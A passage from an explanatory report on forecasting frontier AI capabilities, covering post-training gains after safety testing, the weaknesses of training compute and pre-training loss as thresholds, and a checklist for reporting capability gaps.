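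However, OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would apply directly to reinforcement learning, which effective compute leaves out.

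### Gains that arrive after the test

A forecast based on today's recipe goes out of date as post-training improves. If better methods add 0.3 to the log-odds within six months, the forecast for the checkpoint at 20% rises from 45% to 53% and crosses the threshold, although the base model hasn't changed. This matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model, because it has released the weights or someone has stolen them.

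The 2025 frameworks allowed for such gains but did not quantify them. OpenAI treated any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Anthropic left headroom for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make in the months after testing, and made informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve before the next round. It described both kinds of estimate as open research problems.

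Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to make this kind of forecast. They took the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected for individual techniques and extended the analysis to estimate how fast such gains grow. Their estimates were very rough. They had to guess many parameters, doubted the metric itself, and based the forecast on an "average task" that they could not define well.

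Their main conclusion was that the existing data could not support a good forecast. They called for experiments on how well different techniques combine, and for direct measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities instead of a general compute multiple. Later evidence supports the second recommendation, because gaps differ so much between tasks that an average multiple would be little help in assessing any particular danger.

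### The case against relying on compute alone

Calendar time is a crude substitute for a measured trend, but compute has problems too. In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability.

One reason is that some kinds of training achieve far more per operation than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. (The newer model also spent longer thinking about each question, so training did not produce the whole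 gain.)

Compute totals also tend to leave out compute used on other models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, but the usual count omits the compute used to train the larger one. A distilled base model will therefore lie above a reference curve fitted to ordinary models, and a compute multiple calculated from its own training compute will be too high. The same problem arises with training data written by other models. Tools also create a mismatch between training compute and performance, because they can greatly improve a finished system without additional training.

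Regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine closely, and Epoch AI doesn't conclude that they should abandon it. A developer knows a model's approximate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. The examination itself has to use other tests.

A limit on pre-training loss needs an allowance for the gap, just as a limit on a base model's score does. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, of Anthropic, welcomed the data behind the proposal and considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models at the same limit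 could have very different scores after post-training.

### What a report should contain

Other developers can reuse a published gap only if they know how the researchers measured it. A useful report contains:

- The raw counts: how many tasks each model attempted and solved, and how many only one of them solved. Readers can calculate the gap on any score-based scale from these, along with its standard error.
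- The floor and ceiling, with the evidence for each.
- The reference curve, if the report gives a compute multiple. This includes its slope and standard error, the range of compute and scores it covers, and the date and recipe of the models behind it.
- The post-training recipe, including the amount of reinforcement learning, and whether the base model had finished its learning-rate schedule. The Frontier Model Forum lists comparing models at similar stages of development among its good practices.
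- The inference budget and prompts for both models, since extra attempts, tools or worked examples can change either score.
- The gap on at least two scales, with intervals.
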